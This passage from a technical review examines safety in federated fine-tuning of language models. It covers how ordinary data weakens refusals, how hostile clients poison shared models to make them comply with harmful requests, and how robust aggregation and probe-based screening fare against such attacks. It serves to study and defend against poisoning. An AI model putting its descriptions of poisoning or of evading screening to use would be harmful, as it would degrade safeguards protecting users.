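To isolate the penalty's effect, they trained two clients with $\beta = 0.05$ and again with $\beta = 0$. Without the penalty, the clients' weights fluctuated and diverged, helpfulness levelled off near 0.46 and harmlessness stayed low. With it, the weights moved together and the rewards were better. This supports using the penalty, but only partly supports the explanation that it works by keeping the clients in agreement, because it also pulls each client's own weights towards equality. A run with all weights fixed at 0.5 would have shown how much of the gain came from agreement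 between clients and how much from more equal weights within each client.

The other tests varied one part of the set-up at a time:

- Half the clients switched to a different reward model for helpfulness. The weights and rewards hardly changed.
- With 16 clients instead of eight, the weights behaved almost identically and the final rewards were similar.
- With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two clients, helpfulness rose from 0.48 to 0.70 and harmlessness from 0.08 to 0.11.
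- With conciseness as a third objective, helpfulness rose from 0.48 to 0.65, harmlessness from 0.09 to 0.13 and conciseness from 0.85 to 0.99. FedCMOO reached 0.50, 0.11 and 0.93.

Nourzad and colleagues say that FedCMOO collapsed into producing short answers in the three-objective test, at the expense of the other objectives. But its answers scored lower than FIRM's even for conciseness, so FedCMOO seems to have learned less overall.

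These experiments provide little evidence about clients that disagree about safety, because all clients used the same harmlessness reward model, even in the test with mixed reward models, and none wanted fewer refusals. Harmlessness improved by only a few hundredths wherever the paper gives figures. The scores also come from the reward models that guided the training, and the paper doesn't report a safety score on a separate set of harmful requests. FIRM is a promising way to keep clients with similar objectives from drifting apart when their gradients are noisy, but if the software firm's reward model rewards working exploits, the penalty won't reconcile the firm's objective with the bank's.

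### Averaging adapters

FIRM merges adapters by averaging all the $B$ matrices and all the $A$ matrices separately. This causes the error described at the start, where matrices of opposite sign cancelled a change that both clients had learned. Its size follows the pattern of the other covariances:

$$\frac1N\sum_k B_kA_k - \bar B\,\bar A = \frac1N\sum_k (B_k-\bar B)(A_k-\bar A)$$

It is zero if the clients agree on either matrix, and it grows with the product of their disagreements on both.

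A common starting point makes complete cancellation unlikely. The gradient for $B$ is proportional to $A$, so two clients that both start from $A = 1$ and need the same change push $B$ in the same direction. For complete cancellation, one of them would have to reverse the sign of $A$ within a round. A more typical round might start from $(1, 1)$ and end at $(1.2, 1.2)$ for one client and $(1.0, 1.1)$ for the other. The products, 1.44 and 1.10, average 1.27, while the product of the averages is 1.265. The merge loses 0.005 of an intended change of 0.27, or about 2%. Longer local training and stronger disagreement increase the loss, so methods that limit client drift should limit this error too.

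The server can reduce the loss by averaging the clients' products, as described earlier. Two other remedies make the merge exact:

- **Stack the adapters.** The server places the clients' $B$ matrices side by side, each multiplied by its client weight, and their $A$ matrices on top of each other. The product is the exact average, but the rank grows with the number of clients. Three adapters of rank 8 make one of rank 24.
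- **Freeze one matrix.** All clients keep the same $A$ and train only $B$. Averaging $B$ is then exact, although the model can learn only changes that the fixed $A$ allows.

Freezing $A$ is the easiest method to combine with secure aggregation, because the server needs only the sum of the clients' $B$ matrices. Stacking and averaging products normally require the server to see each client's matrices. A group that wants to keep individual updates hidden therefore has a good reason to freeze $A$, even though the adapter is less flexible.

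## Handling ordinary data that weakens safety

Harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, so the shared model can end up less safe than the one the clients started with, even when every client is honest and the merge is exact. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) drew attention to this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and on Dolly, two sets of general instructions. On average, both models then gave more harmful answers.

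In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for five passes over only 100 Alpaca examples. The attack success rate on the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, as judged by GPT-4o mini, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The training also did some general damage, lowering the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%.

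With a LoRA adapter, the same 100 examples made the model slightly safer, with an attack success rate of 2.4%. With 5,000 examples, the rate reached 44.8%, although the MMLU score fell only three points. Training took about 780 steps with 5,000 examples and at most 20 with 100. A federation that trains for 100 rounds of ten steps is much closer to the 5,000-example run.

### The loss depends on the model, the data and the test

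In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) tried 16 combinations of model and data. They trained each model with LoRA for one pass over harmless data and averaged its refusal rate over seven tests. The table gives the refusal rate before training and the change in percentage points.

| Model | Start | Maths | Code | General (Dolly) | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
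| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Code training lowered one model's average refusal rate by 64.5 points and another's by 0.3, so the software firm can't tell from its data alone how much its training will weaken refusals. The averages also don't show the large differences between tests. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of HarmBench requests but only 22.1% of AdvBench requests.

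Each of these figures comes from a single run. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated each run with five random seeds in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests the model carried out ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the drops after training on general instructions are probably too large to be noise.

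One client's data can also weaken refusals that matter mainly to another client. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on reasoning and on medical assistance. Harmful answers increased in every category of the test, with fraud and deception among the three largest increases. The hospital's data could therefore make the shared model more likely to help with fraud, which is the bank's main concern.

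Fine-tuning on ordinary data doesn't always reduce safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built on and found that UltraMedical was consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. But on a different medical test, *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that the rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 1.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 61.2 for its UltraMedical version. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports more generally that harmless fine-tuning can raise or lower measured safety depending on the benchmark and the judge.

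Larger models also seem to become less safe when fine-tuned on ordinary data. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test built on Japanese medical conversations, medical fine-tuning lowered the safety score of Qwen3-8B from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of Qwen3-32B from 6.40 to 4.85.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

One explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) takes this view and found higher attack success rates after training on maths, sentiment and code. An experiment by Fraser and colleagues suggests that the unfamiliarity of the data matters more than training itself. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The model lost much less safety than when they used the original answers, and one pass over its own Dolly answers made it safer.

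Another explanation is that particular examples cause the damage. *DataShield* (2026) measures how far each training example would push the model in a direction associated with compliance. Training on examples with a small push preserved safety, while training on those with a large push significantly damaged it, even though all the examples were harmless. Other researchers look for examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this approach by training on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. The attack success rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random 100. A second way of ranking the examples gave 66.7%. Careful selection helps, but these rates are still high, so conflicting examples can't be the whole cause.

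Guo and colleagues argue instead that the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. They found that ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0% after training on 100 harmless ones. In a version of the model with extra safety training, starting each answer with a phrase like "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. They also copied the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 97% of its preference for refusing at the first word. This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final layer's state almost completely determines the next word.

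The success of the opening phrase also fits earlier work suggesting that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the parameters. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews this work and describes an "elasticity" effect, in which further training quickly returns a model to behavior learned in its much larger pre-training.

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most relevant explanation for the hospital. A cautious model refuses some harmless requests, and training it to answer them can teach it to refuse less in general, including when a request really is harmful. In the paper's experiments, this effect was large only when the model at first refused many of the harmless requests and couldn't learn a narrow exception for them. Ordinary instruction data had a comparatively modest effect. The hospital's questions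 about lethal doses are the sort of harmless request that a cautious model refuses. Before training, the hospital could count how many of its questions the current model refuses and treat a high count as a warning.

### What averaging does to the loss

Suppose one round of training on the software firm's data would lower the refusal rate by 6 points, while the other two clients' data would not affect it. If the refusal rate changed in proportion to the parameters and the clients had equal weights, the merged model's rate would fall by 2 points. If each of the three clients' data lowered the rate by 6 points, the merged model's rate would also fall by 6. The loss would cancel out only if some clients' data raised the refusal rate, for example with changes of −6, +3 and +3 points.

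Dilution mostly delays the drop in refusals. The next round starts from the merged model, so if the firm's data keeps having the same effect, the drop reaches 6 points after three rounds. To stop it, the other clients' training has to raise refusals again. Neutral data isn't enough for this, but the earlier result with 3% safety examples suggests that a small share of them may be.

More clients don't necessarily help. Client $k$'s update can be written as $m + e_k$, where $m$ is the part that all clients' updates have in common and $e_k$ is specific to that client. The average of $N$ updates is

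$$m + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k e_k$$

If the client-specific parts are unrelated and about equally long, the length of their average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. With 100 clients, the average is a tenth as long as one client's part, while $m$ stays the same. If a few unusual examples at each client cause the loss of safety, averaging should remove much of it. If almost any new material weakens refusals in the same way, as the results of Guo and colleagues suggest, the damage is probably in $m$, which averaging does not shrink.

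Real refusals don't change in proportion to the parameters, so only experiments can settle this. The nearest ones with language models merge separately fine-tuned models, which amounts to one long round of federated training:

- In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), ten pairwise merges of five task-specific models had an average attack success rate of zero on AdvBench when the researchers asked the harmful questions plainly.
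- *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) merged two versions of Gemma-3-1B, one trained to classify harmful requests and the other to refuse them. The result was not a balanced blend, and refusal overwrote recognition.
- *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged safety-trained models with the base models they came from. Scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell towards the base models' level, while hazardous knowledge stayed about the same. This is a clear case of dilution.

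Dilution can also help safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* averaged models from before and after fine-tuning, and the result often kept the safety of the first and the new skills of the second. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers with a safe model. Applied to Llama-3.1 after maths training, it produced a model that was less harmful than the original and slightly more accurate than the fine-tuned one. Both methods merge in a model that is known to be safe, whereas a federation that merges only its clients' updates does not.

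A 2026 survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, warns that merged models may be easier to manipulate than directly trained ones, and that harmless components can combine into a vulnerable model. Testing with plainly worded harmful questions, as was done for the ten pairwise merges, could miss these vulnerabilities.

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) used federated training to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B with ten simulated clients, none of which had hostile data. MD-Judge rated 75.8% of the merged model's answers to AdvBench as safe when the clients' data came from LMSYS-Chat, and 53.9% when it came from WildChat. Ye, Chai and colleagues had earlier found a gap of similar size between the same two collections. The kind of ordinary chat data clearly affects safety, but these scores are only for merged models, so they don't show whether merging reduced or increased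 the loss of safety.

No published experiment appears to have given clients harmless but different data, such as medical, financial and code examples, and compared refusals in the starting model, each client's model and the merged model. It is therefore not yet known whether averaging protects a group like the hospital, the bank and the software firm. The comparison would need several random seeds because of the spread that Fraser and colleagues found.

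### FedDetox: filtering data on the device

Clients without hostile intent may also hold openly harmful data, such as abusive messages or saved attempts to trick a chatbot. *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "unintended data poisoning" and has each client filter its data before training. The filter has to run on a phone, so they compress a large safety classifier into a small one.

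The large classifier is Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters. The small one is MobileBERT, with 25 million, about 320 times fewer. It learns from more than 14,000 requests, 40% of them harmful, by minimising

$$\alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{z_{\text{small}}}{T}\right)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{z_{\text{large}}}{T}\right)\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(y, z_{\text{small}})$$

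Here $z_{\text{small}}$ and $z_{\text{large}}$ are the two classifiers' raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe", $\sigma$ turns scores into probabilities, and $T$ makes those probabilities less extreme. The first term (KL) measures how far apart the two classifiers' probabilities are, so the small classifier also learns how confident the large one is. The second term (CE) penalises the small classifier for departing from the correct label $y$, including on harmful requests that the large classifier missed.

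During federated training, each client runs the small classifier on every request in its data. If the probability of "unsafe" is above a threshold, the client replaces the example with a preference pair that ranks a standard refusal above the original answer. DPO then trains the model to refuse that request.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and ten simulated clients, two of which trained in each of 100 rounds. The clients trained rank-8 adapters, which the server merged with FedAvg. The data contained about 16,000 requests, 40% of them harmful. The first three rows below give attack success rates, and the last two give the share of requests the model fully answered.

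| Test | Starting model | No filter | FedDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests (AdvBench) | 10.8% | 30.8% | 14.0% |
| Role-play and long-context attacks (DAN) | 83.6% | 78.5% | 74.8% |
| Attacks refined over several attempts (TAP) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% |
| Unsafe requests (XSTest) | 24.0% | 44.0% | 25.0% |
| Safe requests that sound unsafe (XSTest) | 92.8% | 97.2% | 94.4% |

FedDetox removed most of the safety damage on direct requests without causing more needless refusals on XSTest, but more elaborate attacks still usually succeeded. Its six-point improvement over the starting model on the refined attacks could be due to chance, because that test used only 100 questions. Oddly, training on unfiltered harmful data made the model more resistant to the role-play attacks.

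The effect on usefulness was mixed:

| Test | Original | Harmless data only | No filter | FedDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 46.9% | 45.8% | 33.9% | 38.9% |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 59.6% | 60.0% | 57.9% | 59.1% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 60.7% | 56.8% | 53.5% | 55.4% |

Knowledge and maths scores came close to those with harmless data. Truthfulness regained only 5 of the 11.9 points it had lost with the harmful data, which seems inconsistent with Zhu and colleagues' description of the loss as minimal.

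Replacing flagged answers worked much better than deleting them. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 14.0% with replacement and 25.6% with deletion. Zhu and colleagues explain that a model that never sees harmful requests in training doesn't learn where to refuse. But the starting model's rate was only 10.8%, and deleting every harmful example would have left only harmless data. The rise to 25.6% therefore suggests that the filter missed many harmful examples, that the harmless data itself weakened refusals, or both.

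Another test started with the base version of the same model, which had no safety training and an attack success rate of 62.8%. Training on unfiltered mixed data left the rate at 58.7%, while FedDetox reduced it to 15.8%. Training on harmless preference data alone produced a similar improvement. So ordinary data can also strengthen refusals, at least in a model that initially refuses little.

Zhu and colleagues created the "unintended" harmful data by swapping the labels on preference pairs from HH-RLHF, so that the worse answer counted as the better one, and adding harmful requests from Sorry-Bench with compliant answers. A saboteur could do the same. A careless client would presumably have many correctly labelled pairs among its harmful requests, so the 20-point rise without a filter probably overstates the damage from carelessness.

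The filter's main weakness for the hospital is that it checks only the request. It could flag a doctor's question about a lethal dose, and training would then teach the model to reject the correct answer. A harmless-looking request with a dangerous answer would pass, and so would the harmless examples that *DataShield* tries to remove. The method suits secure aggregation because the server needs no new information, but the group has to trust each client to run the filter.

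### Social bias and its correction

Training data can also contain prejudices that general safety tests miss. After Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On requests that invited unfair lending, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that justified a decision by attributes such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. If the bank's lending data had this effect on the shared model, the hospital and the software firm would receive the prejudiced model too.

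In experiments for *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* (2023), Chang and Shokri found that a few biased clients unintentionally passed their bias to all the others through a small number of parameters. Zhao, Fang and colleagues studied the same problem in four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters in *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2026). Three simulated clients trained for five rounds, the clean ones on Alpaca and the biased ones on stereotyped answers about gender, race, religion and similar attributes.

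One of their tests, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. An unbiased model would do so 50% of the time. The table gives the distance from 50% after merging with FedAvg, averaged over three runs. Lower is better.

| Model | Start | No biased clients | One of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 19.72 | 18.24 | 21.06 | 19.83 | 20.29 |
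| Mistral 7B | 18.91 | 17.75 | 19.79 | 18.89 | 18.87 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 17.04 | 16.67 | 18.82 | 18.19 | 17.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 15.46 | 14.35 | 17.52 | 16.89 | 17.31 |

With clean clients only, every model became less biased. One biased client reversed this and left the models more biased than three did, so averaging didn't dilute the bias to a third. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model has difficulty fitting conflicting data, but they didn't test this. The differences are also small, mostly one to three points.

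The merging rule had some effect on bias. FedAdam, in which the server treats the average update like a gradient and rescales it using past updates, usually produced the least bias, and FedProx often produced the most. With one biased client, Gemma scored 15.84 with FedAdam, 17.44 with FedProx and 17.52 with FedAvg, but Llama's scores with all three were between 20.86 and 21.26. FedAdam's advantage doesn't seem to come from changing the model less, because with clean data it moved Phi-3's score to 13.12, much further from its starting value than FedAvg did.

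Zhao and colleagues also compared separated data, where each client has only biased or only clean data, with mixed data, where every client has some of both. They report 5–7% more bias with mixed data for all the merging rules. But in their tables, mixed data gave less bias in all 16 comparisons for FedAdam, so it's unclear which arrangement is worse.

Their proposed correction, bias-aware model aggregation (BAMA), gives biased clients less weight. The server tests each client's model on part of CrowS-Pairs and of a similar test, StereoSet, and computes

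$$b_k = \alpha\big(|C_k-50| + |S_k-50|\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-\lambda b_k}}{\sum_i e^{-\lambda b_i}}$$

where $C_k$ and $S_k$ are client $k$'s scores on the two tests, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of the correction. If $\alpha\lambda = 0.1$ and the two distances add up to 45 for one client and 40 for another, the first gets 61% of the second's weight.

With one biased client in three, BAMA reduced bias for every model and merging rule. Under FedAvg, Llama's score fell from 21.06 to 20.01, about a third of the way to its score with clean clients. Gemma's fell from 17.52 to 15.14, about three quarters of the way. Some of this reduction may come from weaker training. As printed, the FedAvg version multiplies each update by both $w_k$ and the client's share of the data, so three identical clients would move the model only a third as far as usual. But the FedAdam version,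 which leaves out the data share, also reduced bias in all four models.

BAMA is evaluated on the same tests that set the weights, so it may be less effective against kinds of bias that those tests don't cover. The server must also see each client's model, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation. A group could replace the bias score with a safety score to protect refusals, but the rule would then reduce the software firm's influence whenever its engineers' legitimate work made its model more willing to write exploits.

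## Detecting and limiting poisoned updates

A client that holds harmful data by accident can filter it before training, as Zhu and colleagues propose. A hostile client has no reason to run the filter, so the server has to protect the shared model using little more than the updates it receives. It can use robust aggregation, which limits the influence of outlying updates, or it can try to recognise hostile updates and lower the weights of the clients that sent them. In experiments, both approaches have stopped some attacks and failed against others, and both can penalise honest clients.

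### How much damage a few clients can do

In 2024, Ye, Chai and colleagues reported the first attack on the safety of a federated language model, and they published the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The hostile clients could choose only their own training data. They tried to make the shared model carry out harmful requests but otherwise behave normally.

Ten simulated clients, three of them hostile, each trained adapters for Llama2-7B on 500 examples. In each of 100 rounds, the server sampled three clients and merged their updates with FedAvg. When the honest clients held LMSYS-Chat data, the safety score (MD-Judge on AdvBench) was 66.15 without hostile clients and 25.96 with them. The MT-Bench score hardly changed, from 4.19 to 4.14, so testing only for usefulness would have missed the attack.

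Even one hostile client in ten lowered the safety score from 79.04 to 54.81, and two lowered it to 36.15, in a version of the experiment that used WildChat data and measured safety by phrase matching. Larger groups were no safer when the hostile share stayed at 30%. The MD-Judge score fell from 55.96 to 11.35 with 50 clients and from 54.62 to 9.42 with 100.

The Llama2-7B in these experiments was the pre-trained version, without any safety training. The honest clients' chat data trained it to refuse harmful requests, while the hostile clients trained it to comply. The results therefore show how far a few clients can stop a model from learning to refuse, but not how quickly the same clients could undo thorough existing safety training.

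Tao and colleagues, who developed Safe-FedLLM, ran a similar attack on two newer models. As before, ten clients had 500 examples each, and the server sampled three of the clients each round. The table gives MD-Judge scores on AdvBench with LMSYS-Chat data.

| Hostile clients | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.77 | 96.15 |
| 2 of 10 | 20.77 | 66.92 |
| 3 of 10 | 14.81 | 44.23 |
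| 4 of 10 | 7.31 | 39.81 |
| 5 of 10 | 7.69 | 24.42 |

With two hostile clients, Llama lost 55 points and Qwen lost 29, so the damage depends heavily on the model. But Llama's MT-Bench score rose from 2.72 to 3.34 as the attack grew.

### How robust merging rules work

Most rules for combining updates robustly come from research on "Byzantine" participants, which may send the server anything. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no fixed weighted average can withstand even one such participant. A client that knows the other updates can choose its own to set the average to any value.

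Suppose five clients send updates of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 9 for a single parameter. The average is 2.82, which is far from every update. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two alternatives that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value, here 1.4. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping one value at each end gives 1.37.

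Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, chooses one client's whole update. If the server expects at most $f$ hostile clients among $n$, it gives client $i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \|u_i - u_j\|^2$$

where $u_i$ is the client's update and $N(i)$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to it. The lowest score wins. With $f = 1$ in the example, each client's score depends on its two nearest neighbours. The update of 1.4 scores 0.05 and wins, while the update of 9 scores 114. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates.

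Other rules compare clients' updates with one another. FoolsGold lowers the weight of clients whose updates are too similar over time, on the assumption that hostile clients share a goal while honest ones have varied data. Krum relies on almost the opposite assumption, that an update resembling several others is likely to be trustworthy. DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes a set number of those that lie furthest along it.

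The guarantees behind these rules need conditions that a group like the hospital, the bank and the software firm can't meet. Yin and colleagues assume that hostile clients are a minority and that everyone's data comes from one distribution. Even then, for a class of well-behaved losses, no method can bring the error below the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\left(\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\right)$$

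where $n$ is here the number of examples per client, $m$ the number of clients and $\alpha$ the hostile share. More clients shrink the second term but leave $\alpha$ as it is. A larger group therefore isn't safer by itself if the hostile share stays the same.

Krum's original guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$, where $f$ of the $n$ clients are hostile, and every honest update must be a noisy estimate of the same gradient. The noise must also be small relative to that gradient. With three hostile clients out of ten, the proof requires the gradient to be more than nine times as long as the typical error in one client's estimate. Larger batches reduce that error, but a bank and a software firm would still be estimating different gradients.

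### Results against the safety attack

Ye, Chai and colleagues tested six robust rules. The table shows MD-Judge scores for two sources of honest data and two sources of harmful data, one public and one machine-generated. Three of the ten clients were hostile in every row except the first.

| Rule | LMSYS-Chat, public | WildChat, public | LMSYS-Chat, generated | WildChat, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
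| FedAvg, no attack | 66.15 | 43.27 | 66.15 | 43.27 |
| FedAvg | 25.96 | 12.31 | 11.35 | 5.78 |
| Median | 23.85 | 10.58 | 13.65 | 10.19 |
| Trimmed mean | 26.35 | 14.04 | 9.62 | 5.96 |
| Krum | 27.88 | 9.42 | 16.73 | 7.89 |
| DnC | 25.38 | 7.12 | 12.12 | 9.04 |
| FoolsGold | 25.00 | 10.96 | 12.12 | 6.35 |
| Residual reweighting | 23.65 | 10.77 | 10.19 | 6.15 |

None of the rules came close to restoring safety. Ye, Chai and colleagues put the largest improvement at 4 points, although their figures include a gain of 5.4 for Krum. When scored by phrase matching, DnC gained 15 points in one setting. AdvBench has 520 requests, so a score near 25 has a standard error of about 2 points, and most of the differences between rules mean little. In a separate test with two hostile clients, Krum and DnC raised the phrase-matching score from 36.15 to 53.08 and 56.73 respectively, but with one hostile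 client both did worse than plain averaging.

Sampling made the rules' task harder. When the server draws 3 clients from 10, of whom 3 are hostile, the chances are

$$P(\text{at least one hostile}) = 1 - \frac{\binom{7}{3}}{\binom{10}{3}} = 1 - \frac{35}{120} \approx 71\%$$

$$P(\text{hostile majority}) = \frac{\binom{3}{2}\binom{7}{1} + \binom{3}{3}}{\binom{10}{3}} = \frac{22}{120} \approx 18\%$$

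Hostile clients would be the majority in about 18 of 100 rounds, and no rule that relies on the majority can help in those rounds. Krum's original condition fails even with one hostile client among three, since $2 \times 1 + 2$ is more than 3. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a bound for a slightly adapted Krum that needs only an honest majority. With one hostile client in three, the chosen update can still lie about 3.5 times as far from the honest average as a typical honest update does, so it can do a lot of harm if the honest clients disagree strongly.

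The server could avoid hostile majorities by sampling at least seven of the ten clients, but it would need to sample nine to satisfy Krum's original condition. When the clients are three organisations that always take part, sampling adds no risk, but a single hostile client makes up a third of the group.

Sampling doesn't explain everything, though. With the same three clients per round, robust rules helped Tao and colleagues' Qwen model much more than their Llama-3.1 model. DnC raised Qwen's score from 44.23 to 67.12. For Llama-3.1 with LMSYS-Chat data and the public harmful data, the largest improvement among seven rules was Multi-Krum's, from 14.81 to 20.58.

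How well a defence works also depends on the kind of attack. In *SafeLM* (2026), the attackers tried to make the model misbehave whenever a fixed trigger appeared. Krum cut the attack's success rate from 91.3% to 23.4%, and the paper's own method, which includes a median filter, cut it to 6.8%. Updates from a trigger attack probably stand out because no honest client trains the model to do anything similar, whereas the safety attack trains it to answer fully and directly, as ordinary chat data does. *Fairis* (2026), which deals with attacks on fairness in classifiers, points out that distance-based rules assume hostile updates are outliers, and argues that a defence has to measure the property under attack. Ye, Chai and colleagues drew a similar conclusion and had the server repair the merged model after training instead of screening updates.

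### Safe-FedLLM's probe

Tao and colleagues kept the screening but gave the server labelled examples to learn from. Before federated training, they simulated local training on honest and harmful data and recorded how the $B$ matrices in the model's first layer changed. They scaled each record to length 1, so that only its direction counted, and fitted a linear classifier, or probe:

$$s = \sigma(a\cdot\tilde x + c)$$

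Here $\tilde x$ is the scaled change, $a$ holds one coefficient for each parameter in it, $c$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability $s$ that the update is hostile. The probe stays fixed during federated training. Tao and colleagues tested three ways of using it:

- **Step level.** The probe checks the adapter after each of the client's ten local steps and flags it if $s$ is at least 0.8. The client's security factor is the share of unflagged steps, with older rounds counting for less.
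- **Client level.** The probe checks only the final update of the round. A formula converts $s$ into a factor, and the server averages this over all the rounds in which the client has taken part.
- **Shadow level.** Each client also trains a second adapter, which the server never merges. If the probe flags a share $\rho$ of its steps, the factor is $(1-\rho)^7$.

The server weights each client by its dataset size multiplied by its factor. If the average factor in a round is below 0.2, the server skips the round and keeps the previous model, because normalising several tiny factors would give hostile clients full influence again.

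The levels differ in strictness. At the client level, an update that the probe scores as certainly hostile still gets a weight factor of 0.13. In a round with two such clients and one clearly honest one, the hostile pair would keep 21% of the total weight, compared with 67% under FedAvg. At the shadow level, a client with every step flagged gets no weight. But a single false alarm halves a client's factor, and three flagged steps out of ten reduce it to 0.08.

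The next table gives MD-Judge scores with three hostile clients in ten, again except in the first row, using the public harmful data.

| Method | Llama, LMSYS-Chat | Llama, WildChat | Qwen, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 75.77 | 53.85 | 96.15 | 95.00 |
| FedAvg | 14.81 | 7.88 | 44.23 | 37.69 |
| Multi-Krum | 20.58 | 4.42 | 59.04 | 60.96 |
| DnC | 16.92 | 6.35 | 67.12 | 64.62 |
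| Step level | 76.35 | 52.50 | 58.46 | 72.12 |
| Client level | 65.96 | 54.81 | 56.73 | 75.77 |
| Shadow level | 77.12 | 51.35 | 96.92 | 95.96 |

The shadow level restored safety almost completely in all four settings. Its score of 77.12 is slightly above the 75.77 without an attack, but the difference is only seven requests and could be chance. The other two levels were less dependable, and both did worse than DnC on Qwen with LMSYS-Chat data.

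Recovery was less complete when half the clients were hostile. With Llama and WildChat data, the shadow level reached 41.54, 12 points below the score without an attack, although the probe detected over 99% of hostile updates and flagged no honest ones. This was probably because half the honest data was missing. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of robust merging among a few hospitals, separates the performance lost to a large hospital's attack from the performance lost because that hospital's honest data is missing. No defence can restore that data, so a fair test should compare the defended model with one trained only by the remaining honest clients.

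### What the probe depends on

The probe works only if the clients' adapters start from the same random values as the adapters used to train it. Otherwise the same training changes $B$ differently, because the gradient for $B$ depends on $A$. Three organisations can agree on a random seed, but Tao and colleagues acknowledge that a shared starting point may be hard to guarantee in practice.

A probe also transfers poorly between models, so a group that changes its base model would probably have to train a new probe. Its precision falls as training goes on, because the shared model moves away from the one the probe was trained on. The step and client levels therefore stop updating the factors after 20 of the 100 rounds, so the factors can't reflect later changes in a client's data. The shadow adapter avoids the problem by staying separate from the merged model. It doubles the number of trained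 parameters and raised the reported graphics memory from 20.6 to 41.2 GB, but training took only 3% longer.

The check also relies on trusting the client, which trains the shadow adapter itself. The server can't verify that the client used the same data for both adapters. In the experiments, hostile clients followed the protocol except in their choice of data, so the results give little evidence of how well the check works against clients that also cheat on it.

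All of these defences, in their ordinary form, require the server to inspect each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents. FoolsGold and the probe's step and client levels would also be difficult to use with phones, because they build up a record of each client over several rounds and most phones take part only once.

### Why one study could separate the updates and another could not

The shadow-level probe distinguished honest from hostile updates almost perfectly, although Ye, Chai and colleagues had found no clear grouping. The two results are compatible because the methods differed. Ye, Chai and colleagues compared whole updates with one another without using labels, whereas Tao and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled updates to find any differences between the two kinds. Tao and colleagues' picture of two separate groups also came partly from linear discriminant analysis,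 which uses the labels to choose the view that best separates the groups.

A small calculation shows how both results can hold. Suppose each update has 10,000 parameters and consists of three parts:

- a shared part of length 10, because all clients learn to answer fully;
- random noise of about 0.1 in every parameter;
- a value in one particular direction, +1 for honest clients and −1 for hostile ones.

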